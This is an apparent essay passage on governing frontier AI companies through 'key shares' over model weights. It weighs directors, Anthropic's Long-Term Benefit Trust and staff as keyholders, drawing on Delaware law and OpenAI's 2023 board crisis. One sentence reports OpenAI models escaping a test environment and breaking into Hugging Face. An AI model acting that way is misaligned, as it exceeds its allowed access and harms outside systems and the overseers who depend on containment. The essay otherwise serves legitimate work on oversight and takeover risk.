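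Delaware has since made such challenges harder, through a change the governor signed on 25 March 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, judges now apply a "heightened" presumption in a director's favour if a listed company's board has decided that the director meets the exchange's criteria for independence and the director isn't a party to the transaction. A challenger can overcome it only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Under the same section, nomination by an interested person isn't, by itself, evidence against a director.

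So Delaware law now gives extra weight to the exchange's definition of independence and limits the weight given to who chose the director. In the study of co-opted boards, however, who chose the director seemed to matter more than the exchange's definition, which did little to predict oversight.

The amendments have held up in court so far. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the state's highest court rejected a constitutional challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. In June, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first ruling to interpret the presumption, in *Ayers v. Foley*. A shareholder of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial had challenged a $50 million share grant to its founder and chairman, William Foley. Three of the directors whose independence was disputed sat with Foley on other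 boards. They also held minority stakes in an entity Foley had invested in, which owns the Vegas Golden Knights ice hockey team.

The judge dismissed the claim about the grant because the shareholder hadn't shown that the board fees or investments mattered much to the directors, or that Foley could deprive them of wealth. An allegation of friendship alone wouldn't have been enough. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, 2026) points out that the quality of the facts matters more than their number. The ruling also extended the presumption beyond the legal protections the amendments created for conflicted deals, to disputes about independence in general.

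The same judge applied the presumption again in August, in *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (LAW.co, 2026). One director had worked for a fellow director's company for more than a decade and earned at least $12 million there. The judge called these facts "particularized, but insubstantial", mainly because the relationship had ended in 2014, ten years before the disputed merger.

That case also illustrates a failure that no test of independence would catch, because keyholders who are free of leadership can still fail to enforce their own rules. According to the complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands leaked confidential figures to his father's investment firm, and an affiliated company then bid for Whole Earth. The board told him to sign a promise to stay out of the sale and put him on leave when he refused. He later resigned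 as chief executive but remained a director, and the board gave him access to confidential material again. The judge found it plausible that the board had been grossly negligent, even though most of its members were disinterested.

Delaware's approach would be a poor model for selecting keyholders because it favors the person whose independence is in doubt. That makes some sense in court, where a weak lawsuit can take up years of a director's time. But nobody has a right to be a keyholder, and rejecting a suitable candidate usually does little more than lengthen the search. If the evidence is unclear, the company should choose someone else.

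Delaware reverses the burden when a board sets up a special committee to decide whether to drop a shareholder's suit. The committee then has to prove its own independence. In an earlier Oracle case, from 2003, a committee of two Stanford professors failed to do so. The people they were investigating included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. Neither committee member depended on Ellison for a salary, but the judge thought they might find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of wrongdoing.

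### Scoring two candidates

Suppose a company is considering two candidates for one keyholder position. Candidate A is a retired university president who has never worked for the company or owned its shares, but has been friends with the chief executive for twenty years. Candidate B is a security engineer who left the company eighteen months ago, still owns some of its shares and barely knows the chief executive. A meets the New York Stock Exchange's independence standard, but B fails it because B worked for the company within the past three years.

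The assessor scores each answer 0 if leadership has no real hold over the candidate, 1 if it has some hold, and 2 if it has a strong hold.

| Question | Candidate A | Score | Candidate B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them? | The chief executive suggested the name | 2 | An outside body ran an open search | 0 |
| Who pays them? | A fixed fee, small next to their pension | 0 | The same fee, plus shares worth a fifth of their savings | 1 |
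| Who can remove them? | The board, by a two-thirds vote | 1 | The board, by a two-thirds vote | 1 |
| Who supplies their information? | Company briefings that they can't easily check | 1 | Company briefings, most of which they can check | 0 |
| What social ties do they have? | Family holidays with the chief executive | 2 | Two brief meetings | 0 |
| What do they hope for next? | Money from the chief executive for a new institute | 1 | Perhaps another job in the AI industry | 1 |
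| Total | | 7 | | 3 |

B looks much more independent, despite failing the formal test. The exact totals don't mean much, because no study shows how many points a friendship should be worth compared with a block of shares. Scoring is mainly useful because it makes the assessor answer every question and show the evidence. Two assessors could score each candidate separately and then discuss where their answers differ.

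A low total can also hide a serious problem. Suppose B's shares made up most of their savings, and leadership decided when former employees could sell. B's score for pay would rise to 2, but the total would rise only to 4, well below A's. Yet leadership could threaten B with financial ruin. The assessor should therefore treat any score of 2 as disqualifying until someone fixes the cause.

Some causes are easier to fix than others. B could sell the shares before starting, or the company could give up its control over sales. The removal rule applies to whoever holds the position, so the company could improve it for either candidate. The company could even run a new search and let an outside body choose A on merit, but A would still be the chief executive's friend.

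B might have the opposite problem and refuse reasonable requests out of resentment if B left on bad terms. The six questions wouldn't reveal this because they only cover what leadership can do to a keyholder. The assessor should ask B's former colleagues why B left, and see how B handles a legitimate request that looks odd.

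## Giving shares to company directors

Company directors are the obvious first candidates for a key share because they already oversee the chief executive. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Everyone in the company therefore recognises a director's authority to refuse a request, while an outsider who refused might be seen as interfering.

Directors also have duties of care and loyalty that courts enforce, and better access to the facts than outsiders. Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, a right that an outside custodian would have to negotiate.

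However, most of this authority belongs to the board as a group. Boards decide by majority vote, and a single director can rarely order anything. A key share would give each director a personal veto that company law doesn't provide, and the majority might instruct a reluctant colleague to use their share. To prevent this, the company would have to write into its charter that whoever holds a key share decides whether to use it.

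### Why directors may find it hard to refuse

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) interprets this as a duty to focus only on creating value for shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess informed directors who act in good faith, so a director could often justify refusing a dangerous request by pointing to possible lawsuits or lost customers. That justification is weakest when the company would profit from a danger borne by outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This allows a director to refuse such a request but doesn't require it.

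Most outside directors also have little time. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says that OpenAI's safety committee is made up entirely of part-time board members. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Many directors also lack technical knowledge. Of three directors OpenAI added in 2024, one had run the Gates Foundation, one had been Sony's top lawyer, and one ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. They are well qualified to oversee a large business but would need expert advice to judge a request for a model without safeguards.

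Directors who own company stock can lose money by refusing a company request. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director until 2023, told a court in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Business ties can have a similar effect. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

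Some directors are also part of the company's leadership. In November 2023, OpenAI's six directors included its chief executive, president and chief scientist. Others may owe their seats to a founder or an investor, since start-up investors often negotiate the right to name a director.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had fewer of these problems than most. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors were apparently obligated only to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity, and that they owned little stock, if any. Sutskever seems to have been an exception. OpenAI had warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

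On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a video call. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair, resigned in protest.

Later testimony by McCauley and Toner suggests how much a board depends on the people it oversees. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley described lies and resistance to oversight, and told the court that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to Newsday, Toner testified that there was no single cause, and that the process began partly when Sutskever confided his own concerns. Without an insider willing to talk, the outside directors might not have acted.

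Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced late on Sunday that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team, Fortune (2023) reported. By Monday, most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave too. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and OpenAI announced a new one made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

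The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them, but they couldn't bear the consequences of using that power. If they had held out, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff, while its researchers rebuilt their work at Microsoft without a similar board overseeing them. A keyholder would face much the same choice if leadership responded to a refusal by threatening to leave and take the staff with them.

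Refusing to release a key share should still be easier to sustain than dismissing a chief executive, because encrypted weights stay locked without anyone's cooperation, while a new chief executive needs employees to keep working. This advantage disappears if a business partner has its own usable copy of the weights. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had wanted to ensure access to the intellectual property the partnership produced, according to GeekWire.

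Altman also took part in discussions about who would oversee him next. GeekWire's *New filings reveal who Microsoft favored and opposed for OpenAI's board* describes a text thread in which he and Microsoft executives discussed candidates. Nadella opposed two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Altman selected the current board. The messages don't prove that, but an assessor checking who suggested the candidates would have reason to worry.

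### A similar failure at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to protect the company's social mission. Most of the directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them. In 2021, the board decided to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories by not renewing the local manufacturer's licence. Unilever responded by giving the manufacturer permanent rights to sell there.

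Unilever later moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors have challenged the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter argue that directors with the power to override investors can harm the investors and defeat their own mission. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and in both the directors tried to do more than block a single request. Ben & Jerry's directors say they had some success with a narrower objection in 2008, when they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

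### The case against OpenAI's directors

Another reading of the OpenAI episode is that the four directors acted badly, and that staff and Microsoft were right to stop them from wrecking the company over a quarrel they couldn't explain. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal, and that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Courthouse News reported that Nadella told the court the board's handling was "amateur city" and complained that directors wouldn't give clear answers.

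Much of this criticism seems fair. WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company, which suggests they prepared poorly. The review's distinction between trust and safety is less convincing, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. WilmerHale was also working for a board that existed only because the previous board had lost the dispute.

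Even if OpenAI's directors were wrong, they lost because of pressure in November from people who didn't yet know what WilmerHale's review would find. The new board hired the firm in December, after Altman had returned. The same pressure could have defeated a board with good evidence, although a clear public explanation might have weakened that pressure. Keyholders should therefore prepare their reasons before they refuse, and decide in advance who will hear them.

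### What replaced the old board

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26 percent stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and agreed not to block it, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

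- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its members.

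The second condition removes much of the conflict of duties that an ordinary director would face. But Not For Private Gain's *November Update* points out that the foundation's right to remove the company's directors isn't exclusive, so a director whom the foundation supports might still lose their seat.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that it had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He reported no pushback. This is encouraging evidence that directors can sustain a limited refusal, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were involved or how much the delays cost.

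It's less clear whether the committee can control what happens inside the company. Its explicit power to halt a model covers releases, but the takeover that Forethought describes could begin with the company's leaders using a model privately. The committee also has the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that phrase. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures. The committee also depends on staff to obey an order to halt a model, and they report to Altman. Key shares would let committee members withhold access themselves.

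The foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. That month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment came about a month before the deadline in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) for the foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. According to a reader's comment on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards.

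Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 but reports owning none of its stock. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. Some readers doubted his independence because he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and hadn't said so publicly. He confirmed signing it but disagreed with a critic's account of what it meant.

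His position, like Kolter's, depends on his fellow directors. Fried and Reiter report that under the nonprofit's 2017 certificate, its directors elect and remove one another. If that rule still applies, the nine directors who also sit on the company's board could remove the two who don't.

### Boards that founders control

Founders have more direct control at several of OpenAI's competitors, where they hold most of the votes and can usually replace any director who resists them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a combined majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, through stock that carries ten votes a share. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, each hold a majority of the votes and also serve as chief executive.

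Alphabet's directors might be able to refuse a request from a hired chief executive if they had the founders' support. Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the directors of Meta and SpaceX respectively, so key shares held by those directors would protect against other executives and rogue employees but probably not against Zuckerberg or Musk.

### Which directors could hold a key share

Executives and investors' nominees should not hold key shares on behalf of the board. Nor should directors who own a significant amount of the company's stock or run one of its major customers. The best candidates sit on a separate body that controls the company, as Kolter and Christiano do, and have no seat on the company's own board. Independent directors of an ordinary company could also serve if no founder controls the votes. Even then, several conditions seem necessary:

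- The charter makes safety the only ground for the keyholder's decision, and the company pays for their legal defence.
- Nobody can remove a keyholder for a refusal, or apply new term limits and codes of conduct to those already serving. Magnum's changes at Ben & Jerry's illustrate the danger.
- Directors have the independent technical advisers that any judging keyholder needs.
- The company can afford a refusal. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch.

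Directors also shouldn't be able to form a quorum by themselves. Suppose all eleven foundation directors at OpenAI held key shares and any six could unlock a model. The nine who also sit on the company's board could then unlock it without Kolter or Christiano. Ensuring that at least one of those two agreed would take a quorum of ten, which would let any two directors block an unlock. A simpler arrangement would give the board only one or two key shares and require agreement from people whom neither the board nor leadership appointed.

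## Giving shares to trustees of a mission trust

Trustees of a mission trust could hold key shares without owning any of the company or answering to its shareholders. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, such as orphaned children, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust holds property to advance a stated aim and has no such beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to say who else can sue the trustees. If the property is a special class of shares in an AI company, the trustees can have great influence over the company without sharing in its profits.

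The main reason to expect trustees to refuse where directors might not is that trustees without shares would lose no money by refusing. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, puts Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion when it lists on the stock market. A director who owned a thousandth of the company would have $1.5 billion in shares, and would lose $75 million if a refusal lowered the share price by 5 percent.

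Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the leading candidate because it already has legal power over a frontier developer. It holds no key shares today. Whether it could hold them depends on how much power it has inside the company, who the trustees are, and who can overrule them.

### What the trust controls

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of the planned listing, describes the trust's powers. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of the seven, though one of its choices also goes to a staff vote. It does this through one of five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that only one of the five classes is for sale.

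| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, including elections for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

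The founders' majority and the trust's majority can coexist because they apply to different votes. The trust chooses most of the board. The founders choose the rest and decide whether shareholder proposals pass, even if every other shareholder disagrees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that selling more Class A stock wouldn't dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of Class A holders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also controls some votes personally. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that own Anthropic shares have given him irrevocable authority to vote them.

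The trust chooses four directors and the founders elect three, so if the founders' directors vote together, they need to persuade only one of the trust's. A vacancy in one of the trust's seats can remove its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the board on 7 October, when one of those four seats was empty. That left three trust-chosen directors and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. The chief executive could therefore have won a vote that split along those lines, even though the trust had the right to choose a majority.

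Because the trust alone can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust still formally makes its own choices, but an assessor should ask whether the committee suggests candidates for the trust's seats, since the studies of company boards give reason to worry when a chief executive's allies draw up the list.

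### From choosing directors to refusing a request

Choosing directors is a slow way to stop a decision. Popular AI reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and another officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate. The trust must approve some of the resulting risk reports jointly with the board. This approval power may be what Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, refers to when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

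Suppose the chief executive put a model without safeguards to private use. The trustees would first have to find out, then persuade the directors they had chosen to act, or replace them. Those directors would have to win a board vote and order the chief executive to stop, and staff would have to enforce the order against their boss. This could take weeks, and it could fail at any step. A trustee with a key share could instead withhold it, if the chief executive needed a quorum to unlock that version of the model.

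In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company must give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. Notice of a plan to transfer a model to another organisation would give a keyholder time to ask questions before the weights moved. But a right to notice doesn't let the trust block the transfer. Notice of transfers also wouldn't help against a leader who uses a model on the company's own servers, since the weights wouldn't move.

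Once most of the founders have left, their special stock will disappear and the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic. This would increase the trust's influence but complicate shared custody, because trustees who effectively choose the chief executive, with no founders to balance them, would be close to being leadership themselves. A custody agreement should therefore require the company to reconsider the trustees' key shares when the founders' stock disappears.

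### How trustees get and keep their places

Anthropic's leaders had a large part in choosing the first trustees. The board picked them after a year-long search, and both Amodeis were on that board. Since then, trustees have served one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by lawyers who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, adds that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new appointments. Leadership therefore learns who is under consideration and can object in private, though consultation does not give it a veto.

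One-year terms are short for a keyholder. A trustee who refused an important request in November might face reappointment in January. The decision would fall to fellow trustees, who could decline to reappoint a difficult colleague without showing misconduct. The risk is tolerable while most trustees are independent, but it grows if leadership wins over a majority of them. That majority could replace the remaining dissenters within a year, and no outside body would have a regular opportunity to correct this.

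Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors, which is a stricter rule than most company directors face. The rule leaves open what fees the company pays them, but donations to their organisations could matter more. Several trustees have run charities or think tanks, and Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to become some of the largest donors in the world if the listing succeeds. There is no evidence that the hope of donations has influenced any trustee, but it would be sensible to ask each one whether their organisation has received, requested or expects gifts from people at Anthropic.

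By late October 2026, the trustees included these four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who comes from global health and is one of the original five
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council, as Anthropic announced on appointing him
- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined in July
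- Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment that month Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported

Turnover has been high. Two of the first five trustees left within a year, including Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), but was no longer listed as a trustee by September. People who are good enough to be trustees get other offers, and some create conflicts. Turnover is a minor nuisance for a body that only elects directors, but each keyholder's departure means cancelling a key share and issuing a new one to someone who needs time to learn the job.

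The S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four became known for work in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, but it weakens the case for trustee keyholders less than it might appear to. Fontaine has handled government secrets, and Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which has to make decisions politicians dislike. Such experience may be harder to find in a keyholder than technical knowledge, which a good adviser can supply.

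### Who can overrule the trustees

For three years, the strongest criticism of the trust was that shareholders might be able to abolish it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental design. It didn't publish the trust agreement or give the thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

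The company's charter was easier to obtain but answered only part of the question. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that in 2024, changes to the charter's provisions on the trust needed the votes of at least 75 percent of the board and had to meet a separate approval threshold. According to loops, by October 2026 the charter barred anyone from converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

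Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design because a supermajority of its investors could end the arrangement. Investors with this override are more willing to put money in and less likely to sabotage a board they can't remove. For shared custody, however, the override is a weakness, because a keyholder whom investors can abolish is least secure when it refuses something very profitable.

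The trust agreement became public with the S-1. On Mowshowitz's reading of the new arrangements, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. This makes the trust safer from outside investors, who can't do much while the founders hold 50.1 percent of general votes, but it gives leadership part of the power to override the trust.

The outcome then depends on the employees. They might well refuse to help a chief executive who was plainly abusing a model. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023 before anyone had investigated the directors' concerns. Anthropic's employees would also have a financial interest in their company's success, and Rijo adds that their special voting stock disappears if they go to work for a rival, so an employee who quits in protest and joins a competitor loses that vote.

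The value of a trustee's key share in a crisis depends on how many employees must vote to overrule the trust and what their vote can change. The share would add little protection if a bare majority could dissolve the trust in an afternoon, but much more if overruling the trust took most of the staff and several months.

An agreement also needs someone to enforce it when trustees neglect their duties. Sharma explains that the filed text gives this right to the trustees who can vote, the company and the holder of the founders' share. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much throughout the case. A tenth of a $1.5 trillion company would be worth $150 billion, and although the required stake would be worth less because many shares carry no vote, few investors could afford it. The most likely enforcers are therefore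 leadership and the trustees themselves, who would have little reason to sue if leadership captured the trust.

State attorneys general can enforce charities' duties, which is how California and Delaware imposed conditions on OpenAI. A purpose trust that isn't a charity has no such overseer unless its agreement creates one. Anthropic could let an outside body with no shares, such as a university or a safety organisation, sue to enforce the custody terms.

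### Whether trustees would hold out

The main argument for trustees is that they own no stock in the company, don't sit on its board, and have no boss there. Having no money at stake removes one reason to give in to pressure. But the outside directors who dismissed Altman also had little or no money at stake, and trustees who cared about Anthropic's mission would also find it hard to ignore a staff threat to leave.

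Trustees would have an easier task than those directors, however, because withholding a key share is easier to sustain than dismissing a chief executive. They would also have a place to explain their decisions, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. It would be better if they could also publish at short notice and without the company's help.

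Most trustees have other demanding work, and critics of the trust reasonably ask how closely part-timers can supervise a company of this size. This is a strong objection to the trust as a general overseer, but a weaker one to trustees as keyholders, because their key shares could be needed only for rare requests, such as unlocking a version of the model without safeguards. That work would fit around another job.

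Keeping trustees informed is a harder problem. Morley and colleagues describe a limited right for trustees to get information from the company. Even a generous right would only partly help trustees who have no technical staff to tell them what to ask for.

The trust's record so far gives limited reassurance. Its older charter gave it the power to elect three of five directors from November 2024, but trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, about 17 months later. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked in August whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda". By October, one of its seats was vacant again. Keyholders have to act within days, and nothing in this history shows that the trust can, although careful searches take time and the trustees may have seen no urgency while they were content with the company.

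The trust also hasn't been through an open conflict with leadership. It may have persuaded leadership in private, as trustees with a good relationship often prefer to do, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so or has never objected. On present evidence, trustees look suitable as procedural keyholders if they can respond quickly, but not yet as judging keyholders.

### Changes that would make trustees workable keyholders

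Anthropic could fix most of these problems by agreement with the trustees. The changes to the trustees' mandate matter most, because better staff and faster responses won't help much if others can overrule the trustees.

- The trust agreement should let trustees hold key shares for a short written list of requests, and refuse them on safety grounds alone. The S-1 describes the trust's purpose as helping to ensure that Anthropic balances its several goals, which include shareholders' financial interests. That is a weaker basis for refusing than the mission-only rule for OpenAI's directors.
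- A vote to overrule, amend or dissolve the trust shouldn't affect its key shares for at least six months. This would leave the founders and employees able to correct a trust that had gone badly wrong, but not during an argument over a particular request. For the same reason, a key share should belong to a named trustee and expire if someone else gains control of the trust's stock.
- A trustee who has refused a request should keep their key share for a fixed period, even if the other trustees decline to reappoint them.
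- The trust should hire two or three technical advisers of its own, on a budget that the company sets years in advance and can't cut.
- Trustees should agree to respond within a set time, with one always on call to begin the review. The trust should fill vacancies by a deadline, or have alternates whom it has already screened.

Vacancies can sharply reduce the chance that a trust is able to act when needed. Suppose the trust has five places and uses its key share only if three trustees agree, and that each trustee has an 80 percent chance of being reachable on a given day. With all five in place, the chance of reaching at least three is about 94 percent. It falls to 82 percent with one vacancy and 51 percent with two. Requiring only a majority of the trustees in office would help the company avoid a lockout, but would let two trustees approve a request when only three are in office. The company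 should keep the requirement at three and make sure all five places stay filled.

Before relying on these arrangements, the company and the trustees should rehearse a refusal. Company leaders could argue for one of the outside auditor's test requests as forcefully as they would for a real one, while the auditor records how long the trustees keep refusing and what information they lack.

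## Giving shares to employees and safety staff

Employees already know things about a request that trustees and outside directors would have to find out. Suppose the chief executive asks for a version of the model without safeguards, to measure how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. A trustee can confirm that the request is authentic and its purpose sounds reasonable, but a member of the safety team knows whether anyone has planned such a test, who would run it and how long it should take. They will notice if the chief executive asks for a month of access to do two days' work.

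Staff may also see signs of misuse before any request arrives, such as a team losing access to its usual logs or a project that nobody will discuss. OpenAI's outside directors acted in 2023 partly because Sutskever, who worked there, confided in them. Because employees are at work every day, they can respond to an urgent request faster than trustees with other jobs.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). A key share would let staff withhold access to a model as well as advise against using it.

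### What leadership holds over staff

An ordinary employee does badly on the six questions about independence. Leadership hires them, pays them and controls much of what they know. In most of the United States, it can also dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

Company stock increases the amount an employee loses if dismissed. Employees usually earn their stock in instalments, often over four years, and lose the remainder if they leave. An engineer with a $4 million grant who is dismissed after one year would lose about $3 million at a constant share price. Stock they already own is less of a problem because they can usually sell it once the company is public. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees sold shares privately before the listing. For stock not yet earned, the company could promise to keep delivering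 it on schedule even if the keyholder leaves or is dismissed.

Loyalty to colleagues is harder to fix. A refusal might delay a product that the keyholder's friends have worked on for a year, and the keyholder still has to work with them every day. Managers can also put pressure on a keyholder without dismissing anyone, by moving the keyholder to another project or closing their team.

### The letter of November 2023

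The best-known case of AI staff taking sides in a fight over control is the letter OpenAI employees wrote after the board dismissed Altman. They threatened to quit and follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. PYMNTS reported on Monday 20 November that more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed. By the end of that day 747 had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus* reported that staff also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. Taylor did join the board.

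One explanation is capture. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some feared retaliation. She was on the losing side, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account would help explain why the signatures accumulated so quickly. People signed by name, so refusing to sign became more conspicuous as the list grew.

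Self-interest could also explain why employees threatened to leave. They told the board in a letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", so they risked little by making the threat. Staying with a collapsing company might have cost them a lot of money, since employees were expecting to sell shares at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

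But many signatories may simply have agreed with the letter. It called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complained that they had given no written evidence for their allegations. WilmerHale's review later criticised the process too. Even an employee who cared only about safety might have signed because they thought moving the whole staff to Microsoft would be worse.

All three motives probably played a part, but the letter can't be used to tell them apart because any of them could have led an employee to sign. A secret ballot would have been more informative. For custody, the near-unanimity matters more than the motives. In a crisis like this one, three staff keyholders would probably have acted together, even though they would have looked like three separate checks on the chief executive.

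Signing the letter meant supporting a popular leader in a dispute that nobody had explained, which is very different from unlocking a dangerous model for that leader's private use. In 2018, by contrast, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That was a fairly small concession for a company of Google's size. Still, the protest suggests that employees may resist a request they can see is wrong, even if they would not support a board against a chief executive they like.

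### Safety teams and exit agreements

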